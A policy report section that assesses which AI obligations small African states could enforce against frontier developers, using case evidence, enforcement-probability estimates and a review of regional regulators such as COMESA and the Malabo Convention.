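Nigeria suspended Twitter, now X, for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president. X later established a legal presence in Nigeria under regulatory pressure, according to Amnesty International Kenya's *Kenya Orders X to Open a Nairobi Office*. This is the best African evidence that blocking can make a foreign platform accept a state's terms, but the suspension was also political retaliation. Uganda's telecoms regulator ordered operators to cut off public internet access in January 2026, two days before a presidential election and in the same week as the Grok blocks.

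Amnesty reports that Kenya's government shut down the internet during protests against new taxes in 2024. Six months after those protests, which people had spread on TikTok and X, the government first ordered social media companies to open local offices (TechCabal, *Kenya wants social media companies to set up physical offices*, 2025). Techpoint Africa reports that the interior minister had just promised to prosecute people who defamed public leaders online. With an election due in 2027, parliament has approved an order on a national cybersecurity agency that will extend state control over social media, according to Gumbihi's *Why government wants social media regulated ahead of 2027 election*.

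Rules on AI images risk restricting political expression. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that unknown people abducted two Kenyans, one of them a cartoonist, after they had shared AI-generated pictures of President William Ruto in a coffin. Kenya's human rights commission had counted 82 abductions since June 2024, and the authorities denied involvement. A ban on AI images of real people without their consent would cover these pictures as well as the ones Grok made. Lawmakers can exclude such political images by banning only sexual ones.

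Local offices are also open to abuse. Amnesty warns that officials could threaten employees in Nairobi to get posts removed quietly, without using the slower legal channels. It accepts that the threat to children is real, and that the same order can both protect them and serve political control. Its conditions for a local office include independent oversight, published figures on removal requests and an appeals process for suspended accounts, none of which Kabogo's order contained.

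Conditions on banks and government contracts are much harder to turn against critics, because they govern how an institution uses AI, not what the public can read. Orders to block payments are riskier, because a government that can block subscriptions to a developer may be tempted to block donations to a protest group.

Kenyan judges have shown that they will restrain the government. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down two provisions that made it a crime to publish false information online. A blocking law could let judges restrain its use by requiring each order to have a judge's approval, a published reason, a narrow target and an expiry date. Malaysia restricted Grok eight days after its first notice, so giving a judge three days to approve the order would not necessarily have delayed it. Nigeria's government would have found it harder to keep Twitter offline for seven months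 if it had needed to justify the suspension in open court every two weeks.

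## Which AI obligations could a small state enforce against a frontier developer?

A small state can probably make a frontier developer register, name a local representative and answer people's requests about their own data. It can probably also stop a service from producing a specific kind of illegal image. It probably cannot make the developer hand over a model for testing before release or remove a dangerous capability. It could enforce duties such as labelling and incident reporting only if a larger market already requires something similar or somebody abroad shares what they know.

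These predictions are for a hypothetical country of 15 million people, roughly the population of Rwanda or Zimbabwe. It has a data protection authority with 30 staff, a law that covers companies abroad and ministers who will back the authority, but no frontier developer has an office there. If one in ten residents uses a developer's chatbot and each user brings in $1 of profit a year, the developer would lose $1.5 million in annual profit by leaving. The scores, probabilities and costs below are this report's own estimates, based on the African record and Kenyan public-sector pay.

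### Five tests

1. Can people inside the country see a breach? Anyone with WhatsApp saw its new privacy policy, and anyone in Nairobi could see Worldcoin's queues.
2. Is the standard simple? Nigeria's consumer commission could prove from official files that Meta had not submitted an audit. The woman who sued Meta in Imo State had to prove what the company did inside its own systems, and she lost.
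3. Is there a local counterparty, meaning somebody in the country who has to answer for the company?
4. Does the sanction work without foreign courts? Nigeria is still negotiating over its $220 million fine, while Malaysia needed only its own internet providers to block Grok.
5. Is compliance cheaper for the company than leaving?

The OpenAI company that a regulator would deal with depends on where users live. OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for the data of its users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. Its British company registered with the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, in November 2023 (*Data Protection Registration Certificate*). For people who live "anywhere else", OpenAI's policy names a company in San Francisco, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that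 tracks companies' terms. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that a small market may have nobody to hold accountable. When the documents, the training and the people harmed are in three different countries, each organisation can truthfully say that the duty belongs to another.

The cost test gives a smallest population for each duty:

N = C / (a × π)

Here N is the population above which staying becomes profitable, C is the yearly cost of compliance, a is the share of residents who use the service and π is the yearly profit per user. If 10 per cent of residents use the service and the yearly profit per user is $1, a representative who costs $20,000 a year is worth paying for in any country with more than 200,000 people, which includes Lesotho. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year is worth paying for only in countries with more than 50 million people.

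The profit figure is the weakest part of this calculation. A company may lose money on free chatbot users, in which case leaving would save it money. But OpenAI apparently expects Africa to be worth more later, since it has chosen a Kenyan firm, WildMango, to promote its products across the continent (The Standard, *OpenAI picks Kenyan firm WildMango to drive AI adoption in Africa*). It has also given the advertising company Aleph exclusive rights to resell ChatGPT advertisements in 44 countries (Aleph, *OpenAI increases its ChatGPT Ads presence in 44 countries*, 2026). Such a reseller can help a regulator because money that local advertisers owe the developer passes through a firm that local courts may be able to reach.

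Dependence on a developer can make a state less willing to enforce its rules. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes free use of Anthropic's models for health and education programmes in poorer countries, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*. A health ministry that relies on donated access has a reason to avoid a dispute with the donor.

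| Obligation | Breach visible | Standard simple | Local counterparty | Sanction works locally | Cheaper than leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and a representative | Yes | Yes | The duty creates one | Partly | Yes |
| Data-subject requests | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lawful basis for training data | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
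| Bans on specific outputs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety documents | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pre-release evaluation | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Compute-based duties | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | No | No | No | No | No |

The chance of enforcing a duty is the product of its chances at each step of the enforcement chain, so adding up the answers would be misleading. A duty whose breach nobody can see will usually fail, however well it does on the other tests. As for the column on sanctions, a state can block a service for breaching any duty, but it will struggle to justify blocking a useful one over a breach whose effects nobody in the country has felt.

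### Registration and a local representative

The best evidence on how frontier developers respond to a duty to name a local representative comes from South Korea. Its privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named separate firms as their Korean representatives despite having subsidiaries there, according to Asia Business Daily. The regulator told them to name the subsidiaries instead. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline, according to Seulgi Son of the news site DigitalToday.

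South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires foreign AI companies to appoint a representative and notify the science ministry, but the government suspended penalties for the first year. At the time of Son's report, only Anthropic had done so. OpenAI had met the deadline that carried a penalty but not yet this one. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the representative has more duties under the AI law. A ministry official told Son that companies worried less about penalties than about how compliance would affect their contracts and their position in international law.

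A small state that copied the Korean rule would have to change the thresholds. The US International Trade Administration lists them as total revenue of about $662 million in the previous year, AI revenue of about $6.6 million, or a million daily users in South Korea. A country where 1.5 million people occasionally use a chatbot might never reach a million daily users. The total revenue test would still cover every large developer if the law counted revenue earned abroad.

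Several African authorities already run this kind of procedure. Tanzania set a registration deadline of 8 April 2026, and Eswatini, which has just over a million people, told organisations to submit maps of the data they hold by 31 March, according to Tech Hive Advisory. These deadlines mostly concern local organisations, so they show that a very small state can run a register but not that OpenAI would sign up.

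Registration also proves little about how a company behaves. TechCabal's *WorldCoin's parent company is indeed registered as a data processor in Kenya* reported that the company was on Kenya's register while crowds queued for iris scans. A Kenyan court later found that the company had collected the scans unlawfully.

### Data-subject requests

Most data protection laws let people ask a company to show, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Someone who gets no answer has dated emails to prove it, so the authority does not have to investigate much.

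Developers already have procedures for handling requests for personal data. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies offering language models still use the terms of Europe's data protection regulation in their privacy policies, including in countries where it does not apply. A policy that promises access to data doesn't show that the company replies on time, but a company that answers requests from Germans can answer Zimbabweans through the same web form for a few dollars each.

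The prediction of success covers only account data. A company can erase a person's account and chat history, but it cannot easily find and remove that person's details from a trained model.

### A lawful basis for training data

Data protection laws allow a company to use personal data only on certain grounds, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. Outsiders seldom know whose data a developer used, and judges disagree about which grounds are sufficient. Brazil could act because Meta announced its plan to use personal data, but it never decided whether the plan was lawful.

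Meta's later conduct suggests that it sees more legal risk in the European Union, the UK and South Korea than elsewhere. According to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Meta excluded all three in December 2025 when it began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertisements and posts. Users elsewhere could not opt out. The update concerned advertising, not training, but the same kind of law governs both.

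The three excluded markets all have wealthy populations of more than 50 million and active regulators. A country of 15 million is unlikely to join them by itself. It could more plausibly demand an exclusion or an opt-out that Meta already provides elsewhere, which would reduce the company's advertising revenue somewhat but require very little engineering.

### Labels on AI-generated content

A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is easy to check, since an official only has to open the chatbot and look. A duty to mark AI-generated images, sound and video is much harder to check, because an official who finds an unmarked picture cannot tell which company's model made it or whether somebody cropped the mark out.

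Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains both duties. Okoro and Radeljić report that it began to apply on 2 August 2026 and requires disclosure or technical marking for deepfakes and some other generated content. If developers build the marks for Europe, a small state could ask for the same marks and for the software that reads them. Confidence in this is low because the European duty is only four months old and nobody yet knows how well companies will follow it.

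### Bans on specific outputs

The dispute over Grok is the best evidence that a state outside the largest markets can enforce a ban on a particular output. The victims could see the pictures, officials needed no expertise to recognise them, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all had the means to block the service. During its block Malaysia also appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). According to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily, xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market.

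All three countries are larger than the one in the prediction. Malaysia, the smallest, has about 35 million people. A country of 15 million would have less leverage over X, but it might not need it, because X has promised to switch the function off wherever such images are illegal, according to DW.

However, X decides which countries' laws count. An opinion article in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, criticised the company for not applying the limit everywhere and pointed out that South African law already makes such conduct a crime. An authority can check whether X has switched the function off by trying it on a local phone.

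No filter is perfect, so "enforceable" here means making the images much harder to produce. The non-profit AI Forensics could still get round X's restrictions after X announced them, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*.

### Published safety documents

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety document, but outsiders can rarely check whether it is accurate or complete. Larger jurisdictions already require some of these documents, and a company that has written one for Europe or California can publish it worldwide at no extra cost.

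A small state's best rule would require companies to publish locally whatever they have published elsewhere. The state would get no information that wasn't already public, but companies would have a legal duty to keep the documents available and would face a penalty for false statements made locally. A rule requiring a new document would be harder to enforce, and without a publication clause the authority might never see the document. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment rules in their twenty jurisdictions require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not require this.

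### Incident reporting

An authority cannot notice an incident that a company hides, because the company both sees the problem and decides whether to report it. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, call this detection asymmetry. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union has imposed a binding duty on AI providers to report serious incidents, so the smaller countries in their study have no record of enforcing such a duty.

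Organisations in South Africa filed 2,374 breach notices in a year, many for breaches that nobody else would have discovered. This is a reason for some optimism, but nearly all of the regulator's known cases concern domestic organisations, which have more reason to fear it than foreign ones do.

Help from abroad could make an incident-reporting duty useful. The law could require developers to send the authority a copy of any report they make to the European AI Office, on the same day. The authority could then detect a breach if the European report became public or a European official mentioned it. It could also check the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues, so one official could read every entry by covering fewer than two each working day.

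### Pre-release evaluation

If a country required a developer to submit its model before release, the developer could delay the worldwide release until it had the result or release everywhere except that country. Skipping the country in the prediction would cost it $125,000 a month, while delaying a worldwide release by a month would cost the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue about $42 million. The developer will leave the country out unless it can test for that country while selling to all the others.

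Developers already delay some releases in markets much larger than a small state's. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7 per cent.

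### Compute-based duties

A duty can also depend on how much computing power the developer used to train a model. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies above it may have to run a risk-management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

A computing threshold is a simple standard, but only the developer and whoever rents it the computers know how much computing it used. Published estimates are good enough for deciding which companies to write to, and Schwab and colleagues used them for a similar purpose, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They are weaker evidence in court if the company disputes them. Engineers are working on hardware and cryptographic methods that could prove how much computing a company used without revealing the model. If these work,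 a small state could ask for the proof, though it would still need leverage to get it.

### Limits on dangerous capabilities

A rule might forbid a developer to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. To enforce it, officials would need to define the capability, test for it and stop the release. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety concern a use of AI, 24 concern a capability and the rest concern an outcome. None defines the level of capability at which it takes effect, and only about a fifth of the capability prohibitions are in binding law. Of all the prohibitions, 56 per cent do not specify who would notice a breach.

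A small state can still forbid people from using a chatbot to help make a weapon. Police can arrest someone in Harare who tries, if they find out in time.

### Ten predictions

"Enforceable" means the authority has at least a 50 per cent chance of getting a given developer to comply within two years, using only its own powers and those of other bodies in its state. "Only with help" means its chance alone is lower, but rises above 50 per cent if a larger market already requires something similar or a foreign regulator or tester shares information. "Not alone" means such help would not be enough, because the developer would still have to give in to a state with little leverage. High confidence means about a 90 per cent chance that the prediction is right, medium about 70 per cent and low about 55 per cent.

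| Obligation | Prediction | Confidence | Observation that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and a representative | Enforceable | Medium | Two small states penalise failure to register, and most frontier developers still have not registered two years later |
| Data-subject requests (account data) | Enforceable | Medium | Developers ignore most of an authority's orders to reply for a year |
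| Lawful basis for training data | Only with help | Medium | A small state stops a developer from training on residents' data before any large market has done so |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Only with help | Low | A developer marks images for a small state although it does not mark them in Europe |
| Bans on specific outputs | Enforceable | Medium | A small state blocks a service for a month and the banned images stay as easy to make |
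| Published safety documents | Only with help | High | A small state obtains a document that the developer has published nowhere else |
| Incident reporting | Only with help | Medium | A small state's order brings out an incident that no other authority knew about |
| Pre-release evaluation | Not alone | High | A developer that objects still waits for a small state's test results before releasing a model there |
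| Compute-based duties | Not alone | Medium | A developer that has refused hands over its training records after a small state's order |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Not alone | High | A developer removes a capability because one small state ordered it |

Here, a small state has fewer than 20 million people. If the confidence levels are about right, two or three of the ten predictions will be wrong. The five tests come from about a dozen cases, so they were bound to fit those cases to some extent, and only new cases can show how reliable they are. Most of the cases were against Meta or X, and X is a poor stand-in for a developer that earns most of its money from business customers.

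### An easy case: naming a representative

Suppose that a developer sells chatbot subscriptions in the country and has not named a representative. The working days below include an appeal.

| Step | What the authority does | Staff days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search its own register and the company's privacy policy | 1 | 99% |
| Establish jurisdiction | Show that the company offers the service to residents | 5 | 90% |
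| Investigate | Write to the company and record the answer or the silence | 5 | 95% |
| Decide | Offer a hearing, then issue an order | 10 | 90% |
| Survive appeal | Argue the case in court | 40 | 90% |
| Compel | Get banks to hold back subscription payments, and check the result | 10 | 50% |

The whole process takes 71 days of staff time, or 31 if the company does not appeal. At the average pay in Kenya's data protection office, about $73 a working day, that costs $5,200 with an appeal and $2,300 without one. An outside lawyer for the appeal might add $20,000. The office's 30 employees work about 6,600 days a year in total, so even a case that goes to appeal takes about 1 per cent of their time.

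The chances multiply to about 34 per cent for a company that resists to the end. Many companies would not resist that long, because appointing a representative costs less than a court case. If four in ten developers registered after the first letter, the overall chance would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.34, or about 60 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the share that registers early. If only one in ten did, the overall chance would be about 41 per cent and the prediction in the table would be wrong.

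A small state can most easily improve its chances of enforcement by obtaining power over payments to the developer before sending its first letter, because the developer then knows how the case would end. Kenya's demands that X open an office illustrate the difficulty of enforcing rules without that power.

### A hard case: testing a model before release

Now suppose the law requires developers to submit each new model 60 working days before release. Officials would test whether the model, with its safeguards switched off, helps a novice make a biological weapon. A developer releases a model without submitting it.

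| Step | What the authority does | Staff days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that the model is on sale | 5 | 95% |
| Establish jurisdiction | Show that the law covers a release made abroad | 10 | 60% |
| Investigate | Obtain the model and have six specialists test it for 60 days | 360 | 5% |
| Decide | Show that the result breaks the standard | 30 | 50% |
| Survive appeal | Defend the tests against the company's experts | 100 | 60% |
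| Compel | Block the model and keep it blocked | 20 | 20% |

This chain takes 525 staff days. If the specialists earn $60,000 a year, their pay comes to about $110,000. Laboratory work, computing and outside experts might cost $100,000, and the appeal $150,000, for a total of about $360,000. Kenya's data protection office spent about $325,000 on all its investigations and enforcement in a year, excluding salaries.

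The chance of success is about 0.2 per cent. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the model, because the developer keeps it on computers abroad and the American government could forbid the transfer, as it did for 18 days in June 2026. Hiring twenty specialists instead of six would not make the model easier to obtain. If the developer opened its records, the chance would rise to only about 3 per cent, because the authority would still have to win in court and enforce a block that a VPN can evade.

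The authority would also have to repeat the work for each new model. The four companies in GovAI's study released about 47 models a year on average. Testing each for 360 staff days would need 77 specialists, more than twice the authority's entire staff. It could test only the most capable models, but it would have to identify them before anyone had tested them.

In practice the authority would stop after a few weeks of unanswered letters and lose perhaps $3,000. The damage to its reputation would be greater, since other companies would have seen it give up.

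### Would developers comply anyway?

A small state might not need to enforce a duty if developers follow the strictest rules everywhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, because European standards spread through companies that would rather run one system than several. The argument looks even stronger for AI than it did for personal data, because a frontier developer usually sells the same model in every country.

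The evidence is mixed, and it depends largely on where a company has to make the change. If the company has to alter the model or a system that all its users share, everyone benefits. X stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes, and the change applied to users everywhere. Some privacy policies also keep European terms for users worldwide.

Iradukunda (2025), cited by Schwab and colleagues, applies this reasoning to frontier safety. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out safety measures for the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code should become the worldwide standard for the companies that sign it.

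If a company can limit a change to one country, only users in that country benefit from its law. X limited its other restriction on Grok by country, and Meta left three markets out of its advertising change. Companies can easily limit documents by country too. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* found little trace of the AI Act in companies' policies, and only the French company Mistral mentioned the Act explicitly.

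Companies can also keep a model out of a strict market instead of changing it. GovAI found no delay for the European Union in about nine out of ten releases, so strict rules did not usually keep models away. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Euronews (2026), companies most often blame the EU's competition, AI and data protection laws for the delays. They have an interest in blaming regulation, but a shortage of staff or computers would not easily explain repeated delays in Europe.

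A related debate is whether other governments copy the EU AI Act itself. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think-tank CEPA, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, apart from Peru, whose AI laws lacked oversight. Kenya's bill is at least a partial copy. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers the alternative that the European law is one approach among several and governments learn from each other.

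A small state that copies European rules is more likely to benefit without having to force compliance, because a company can offer the features it has already built for Europe. TechCabal reports that newer African data protection rules respond more to local problems, such as digital lending, than to the European model. These rules may protect people better, but a developer has no existing feature that satisfies them, so the authority has to rely more on its own leverage.

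Voluntary compliance therefore strengthens some of the predictions but does not change any of the three "not alone" duties. Zambians may well be safer because European rules made a developer test its model, but their government cannot demand the results, insist on a further test or make the developer test in local languages. A safeguard that works in English or French may fail in Bemba or Shona. Adams and colleagues found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it.

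### Could AI tools make up for a small staff?

AI tools already do some of the work that a small regulator cannot afford. An authority could have a model sort companies' annual reports and an official check the results, much as Schwab and colleagues did with legal texts. ConductAtlas offers same-day alerts when a company changes its terms. These would have informed any authority of Meta's training plans or a missing representative without it having to write to the company. No African authority has yet published results from such tools, so their value to a regulator can only be estimated.

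Testing chatbots from outside looks like the most useful application. Suppose the authority puts 200 questions to five chatbots every month, each in three local languages, to check for banned images, missing notices and dangerous medical advice. At two minutes each, an official would need 100 hours to read the 3,000 answers. If a model sorts the answers first, and officials read the 10% it flags plus a random 5% of the total, they need 15 hours. The random sample lets them estimate how many bad answers the model missed.

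Better detection would mainly help authorities enforce duties whose breaches are visible once somebody looks. If an authority has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a breach and a 30 per cent chance of then completing the remaining enforcement steps, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of noticing to 80 per cent doubles the success rate to 24 per cent.

Better tools would change the hard case much less. If they cut the testing of each model from 360 staff days to 36, the authority could examine all 47 releases a year with eight specialists instead of 77, and a rich donor could pay for eight. But the authority would still have a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each model before release, and the overall chance of success would stay at 0.2 per cent. AI tools would help with evaluation only after somebody else had secured access to the models.

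Chatbots also create new work for data protection authorities. People can use them to write complaints, and companies can use them to write long replies, so an authority that already has 20 complaints for each employee could fall further behind. Officials who send complainants' details to a foreign model would have to follow the data transfer rules they enforce.

Dependence on the developer is a more awkward problem. An authority that investigates a company with that company's own model could lose access during the case, or a judge might question whether the model was neutral. The authority can avoid both problems by running a model that anyone can download on its own computers, although such models are less capable than the best commercial ones.

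An appeal court would also want to know how the authority reached its finding. Staff would have to save each question and answer with the date and version of the service, and an official would have to repeat the important tests by hand before the authority issued an order.

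## Could a regional regulator do what national ones cannot?

A regional regulator lets several states investigate or decide cases jointly. Such a body could probably win more from a frontier developer than a small state acting alone, but Africa does not yet have one for data protection or AI. It has a network of national authorities, a treaty and two regional blocs working on common rules, all of which leave decisions about companies to national officials.

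### What pooling could add

The most obvious gain is shared staff. An authority with 30 employees can't keep a machine-learning engineer or a biologist busy all year, but twelve authorities could share one team. The AI guidelines would cost Lesotho about 7 US cents per inhabitant if it worked alone, but 0.04 cents per person if the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), with roughly 400 million people, shared the work.

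A bloc also has more bargaining power than a single country. On the earlier assumptions, a developer would lose $40 million a year by leaving SADC, compared with $1.5 million by leaving a country of 15 million people. Even if 3 per cent of people used its chatbot, instead of 10 per cent, it would lose $12 million a year, so a testing programme costing $5 million a year would still be cheaper than leaving.

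But SADC's size would not be enough to make a developer delay a model's release. Leaving SADC out for a month would cost the developer about $3.3 million, far less than the $42 million it would lose by delaying the release worldwide. The bloc could plausibly get a model tested after its release, but the developer would still launch elsewhere first.

Finally, a regional regulator could bring one case in place of many. Nigeria's consumer commission and South Africa's Information Regulator each spent about three years on the same WhatsApp policy. If twelve small states each took a developer to court for failing to name a representative, at about $25,000 a case, they would spend $300,000 between them. But a defeat in a single regional case would count in all twelve countries.

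### What it requires

States would first need common rules. Fine ceilings differ so much between Kenya and Nigeria that a joint decision under today's laws would have no obvious maximum fine. States would also have to delegate powers to the regulator, since an official in Nairobi cannot give orders to a bank in Kampala. The regulator would need funding that members could not cut off after an unwelcome decision.

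A regional regulator would also need a court where companies could appeal, and national judges willing to enforce the result. Southern Africa's history is discouraging. The SADC Tribunal ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had unlawfully taken land from white farmers. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and in 2010 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal. They later decided that any new tribunal should hear only disputes between states, which would leave a developer or a victim with no regional court.

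### What exists for data and AI

Authorities founded the Network of African Data Protection Authorities (NADPA-RAPDP, from its English and French initials) in Ouagadougou in September 2016 as a platform for exchange and cooperation. It has more than 30 member authorities and meets yearly for peer review. Its permanent secretariat is in Morocco, according to Eswatini's communications regulator (ESCCOM, 2023).

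At the meeting in Abidjan in May 2026, 24 delegations adopted a declaration and a roadmap to 2030. In the declaration, they acknowledged that authorities lack money, independence and technical capacity, and warned that uncoordinated national laws weaken Africa's voice abroad, according to APA News' *Africa adopts five year roadmap for digital sovereignty* (2026). They also recommended a common African doctrine on enforcement, and the next conference is supposed to audit what members have done. An audit may embarrass an idle authority, but the network cannot fine a company or overrule a member. Kenya's data commissioner, the outgoing vice-chair, called for closer collaboration on enforcement and continued support for the secretariat, according to the ODPC's *NADPA AGM Conference in Côte d'Ivoire*.

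The Malabo Convention, the continent's treaty on data protection and cybersecurity, took almost nine years to enter into force. The African Union (2014) adopted it in June 2014, and Mauritania deposited the last of the 15 ratifications it needed in May 2023. The African Union's official list (2024) had 16 ratifications in July 2024. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have since ratified, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026), which would make 19. The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026) counts 20.

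Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which have brought most of the cases against foreign technology companies, were not among the 16. Kenya's cabinet approved ratification in 2025, but the National Assembly had still not voted by September 2026 (Naliaka, 2026, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*). A policy brief that Naliaka describes attributes part of the delay to a belief that Kenyan law is already better. The brief favours ratification but lists the lack of cross-border enforcement mechanisms among the treaty's gaps.

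*The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (Chatham House, 2025) says the African Union's Malabo Convention has progressed slowly partly because it combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, which African countries have generally covered in separate laws. Bouke, Alshatebi and colleagues add in *African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* (2023) that members have to fit the convention to civil, common, customary and religious law.

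Under the convention, national authorities issue fines and orders. The African Union's monitoring mechanism may gather information, advise governments and report on their progress. The treaty provides no court, so states that disagree about it must negotiate or use mediation.

Ratifying the treaty commits a state to little in practice. The treaty requires every party to have an independent data protection authority whose members are not in the government. Niger ratified it in 2022 but abolished its authority in June 2026, and no regional official has the power to reverse that. Lesotho has also ratified it and still has no data protection commission.

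West Africa has the most developed regional law. In 2010, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted an act that set common data protection principles and required each member to set up, fund and empower its own authority (ECOWAS, 2010). The bloc's leaders adopted a revised act on 19 July 2026 (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2026). According to Francky Lukanda, a lawyer in Abidjan, the revised act strengthens national authorities' independence, encourages cooperation and sets stricter safeguards for sending data outside Africa (*ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, 2026). Lukanda expects more coordinated investigations, but members still have to carry out the act through national law.

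The Malabo Convention and the 2010 act both go partway toward a shared representative. A company that files a declaration with an authority must name a representative only if it has no establishment in any member state, so an office in Ghana could also be the contact for Togo's authority. But neither text gives the Togolese authority any power over that office.

In southern Africa, officials from SADC states met on 12 February 2026 to discuss forming a bloc of data protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory. They also discussed a yearly strategy for taking part together in international meetings, which is diplomacy more than enforcement. In April, SADC held a meeting to validate a strategy for harmonising members' data protection and cybersecurity rules. It had earlier asked Zimbabwe to host a regional training centre for data protection officers (Bulawayo24's *SADC endorses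 Zimbabwe for data protection training hub*).

The bloc could build on the region's existing association of communications regulators. MISA, a media freedom organisation in southern Africa, has pointed out that Zimbabwe's and Eswatini's data protection authorities already belong to it because they are also telecoms regulators. Using the association would save the cost of a new secretariat, but South Africa's Information Regulator is not a telecoms regulator and would have to join from outside.

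Regional work on AI is at an earlier stage. The East African Community has validated an AI strategy for 2026 to 2031. In a United Nations University brief, Arnold (2026) argues that SADC needs to coordinate on AI oversight, but finds that its members' controlled trials of new technology are mostly in finance and seldom involve data protection authorities.

| Arrangement | Members | Who can issue a binding decision against a company? |
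|---|---|---|
| Network of African authorities | More than 30 authorities | Nobody |
| Malabo Convention | 19 or 20 states | National authorities only |
| ECOWAS data protection act | 12 states | National authorities only |
| SADC bloc of authorities | Under discussion | Nobody |
| East African AI strategy | East African Community | Nobody |

### A regional regulator that works: COMESA

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) has 21 member states, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya but not Nigeria or South Africa. Its competition commission, in Lilongwe, Malawi, decides on mergers that affect more than one member. Ministers adopted the commission's regulations in 2004, but it did not open until January 2013.

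Companies have a strong reason to notify the commission of mergers themselves. If they fail to notify a merger when required, it has no legal effect in the common market, so the buyer could not rely on the contract in a member state's courts. The commission can also fine the companies up to 10 per cent of their turnover in the region. Because lawyers for both sides want approval, the commission has almost no problem detecting mergers.

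Merger notification fees also fund the commission's work. Under rules from 2015, merging companies paid 0.1 per cent of their combined turnover or assets in the region, up to $200,000. It shares about half of the fees with the member states concerned, which gives national governments a reason to support the commission.

COMESA's fines are modest. In 2022 it fined the phone-mast company Helios Towers about $102,000 for notifying a deal late. In 2023 it fined the Confederation of African Football and the broadcaster beIN $300,000 each over the sale of television rights. Nigeria's consumer commission, acting alone, fined Meta several hundred times as much. This is partly because COMESA's cases concerned smaller companies, but it is also evidence that a regional body can process paperwork competently without enforcing its rules boldly.

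The commission has a short record in digital markets. It investigated the terms that Jumia, an online marketplace, set for its customers, and Jumia agreed to change them. It has not forced a company of Meta's size to change its business. Regulations adopted in late 2025 give it more explicit powers over digital markets, but it is too early to judge their effect.

National regulators still claimed a role. For several years lawyers disagreed over whether companies also had to notify Kenya's competition authority, until Kenya issued rules in 2019 that settled most of the question. A regional AI regulator should expect a similar dispute, especially in countries that have just created an AI commissioner.

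To copy COMESA's method, an AI regulator would have to offer companies something they need. A frontier developer needs no approval to put a chatbot online. But if member states agreed to let banks pass on subscription payments only to developers on a regional register, developers would have a reason to register, and the regulator could charge them a fee.

West Africa is trying the same model in competition law. A 2008 act created the ECOWAS Regional Competition Authority, but the authority held its first annual conference only in September 2026. Nearly 300 people from twelve member states attended the event in The Gambia (ECOWAS's *Closing of ERCA's Inaugural Annual Conference*).

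### The African Medicines Agency and the cost of starting

The African Medicines Agency resembles an AI regulator more closely, because judging a new drug requires scientists who are in short supply and most of the evidence belongs to the manufacturer. The African Union adopted the treaty creating the agency in February 2019. The treaty entered into force in November 2021, after 15 ratifications, and leaders chose Rwanda as host in 2022. The agency's first director-general was appointed in June 2025, more than six years after the treaty was adopted.

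Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest medicines markets, were not among the first 15 states to ratify. Much of the early money came from outside Africa. The European Commission and the Gates Foundation promised more than €100 million over five years for the agency and related work on African medicines regulation.

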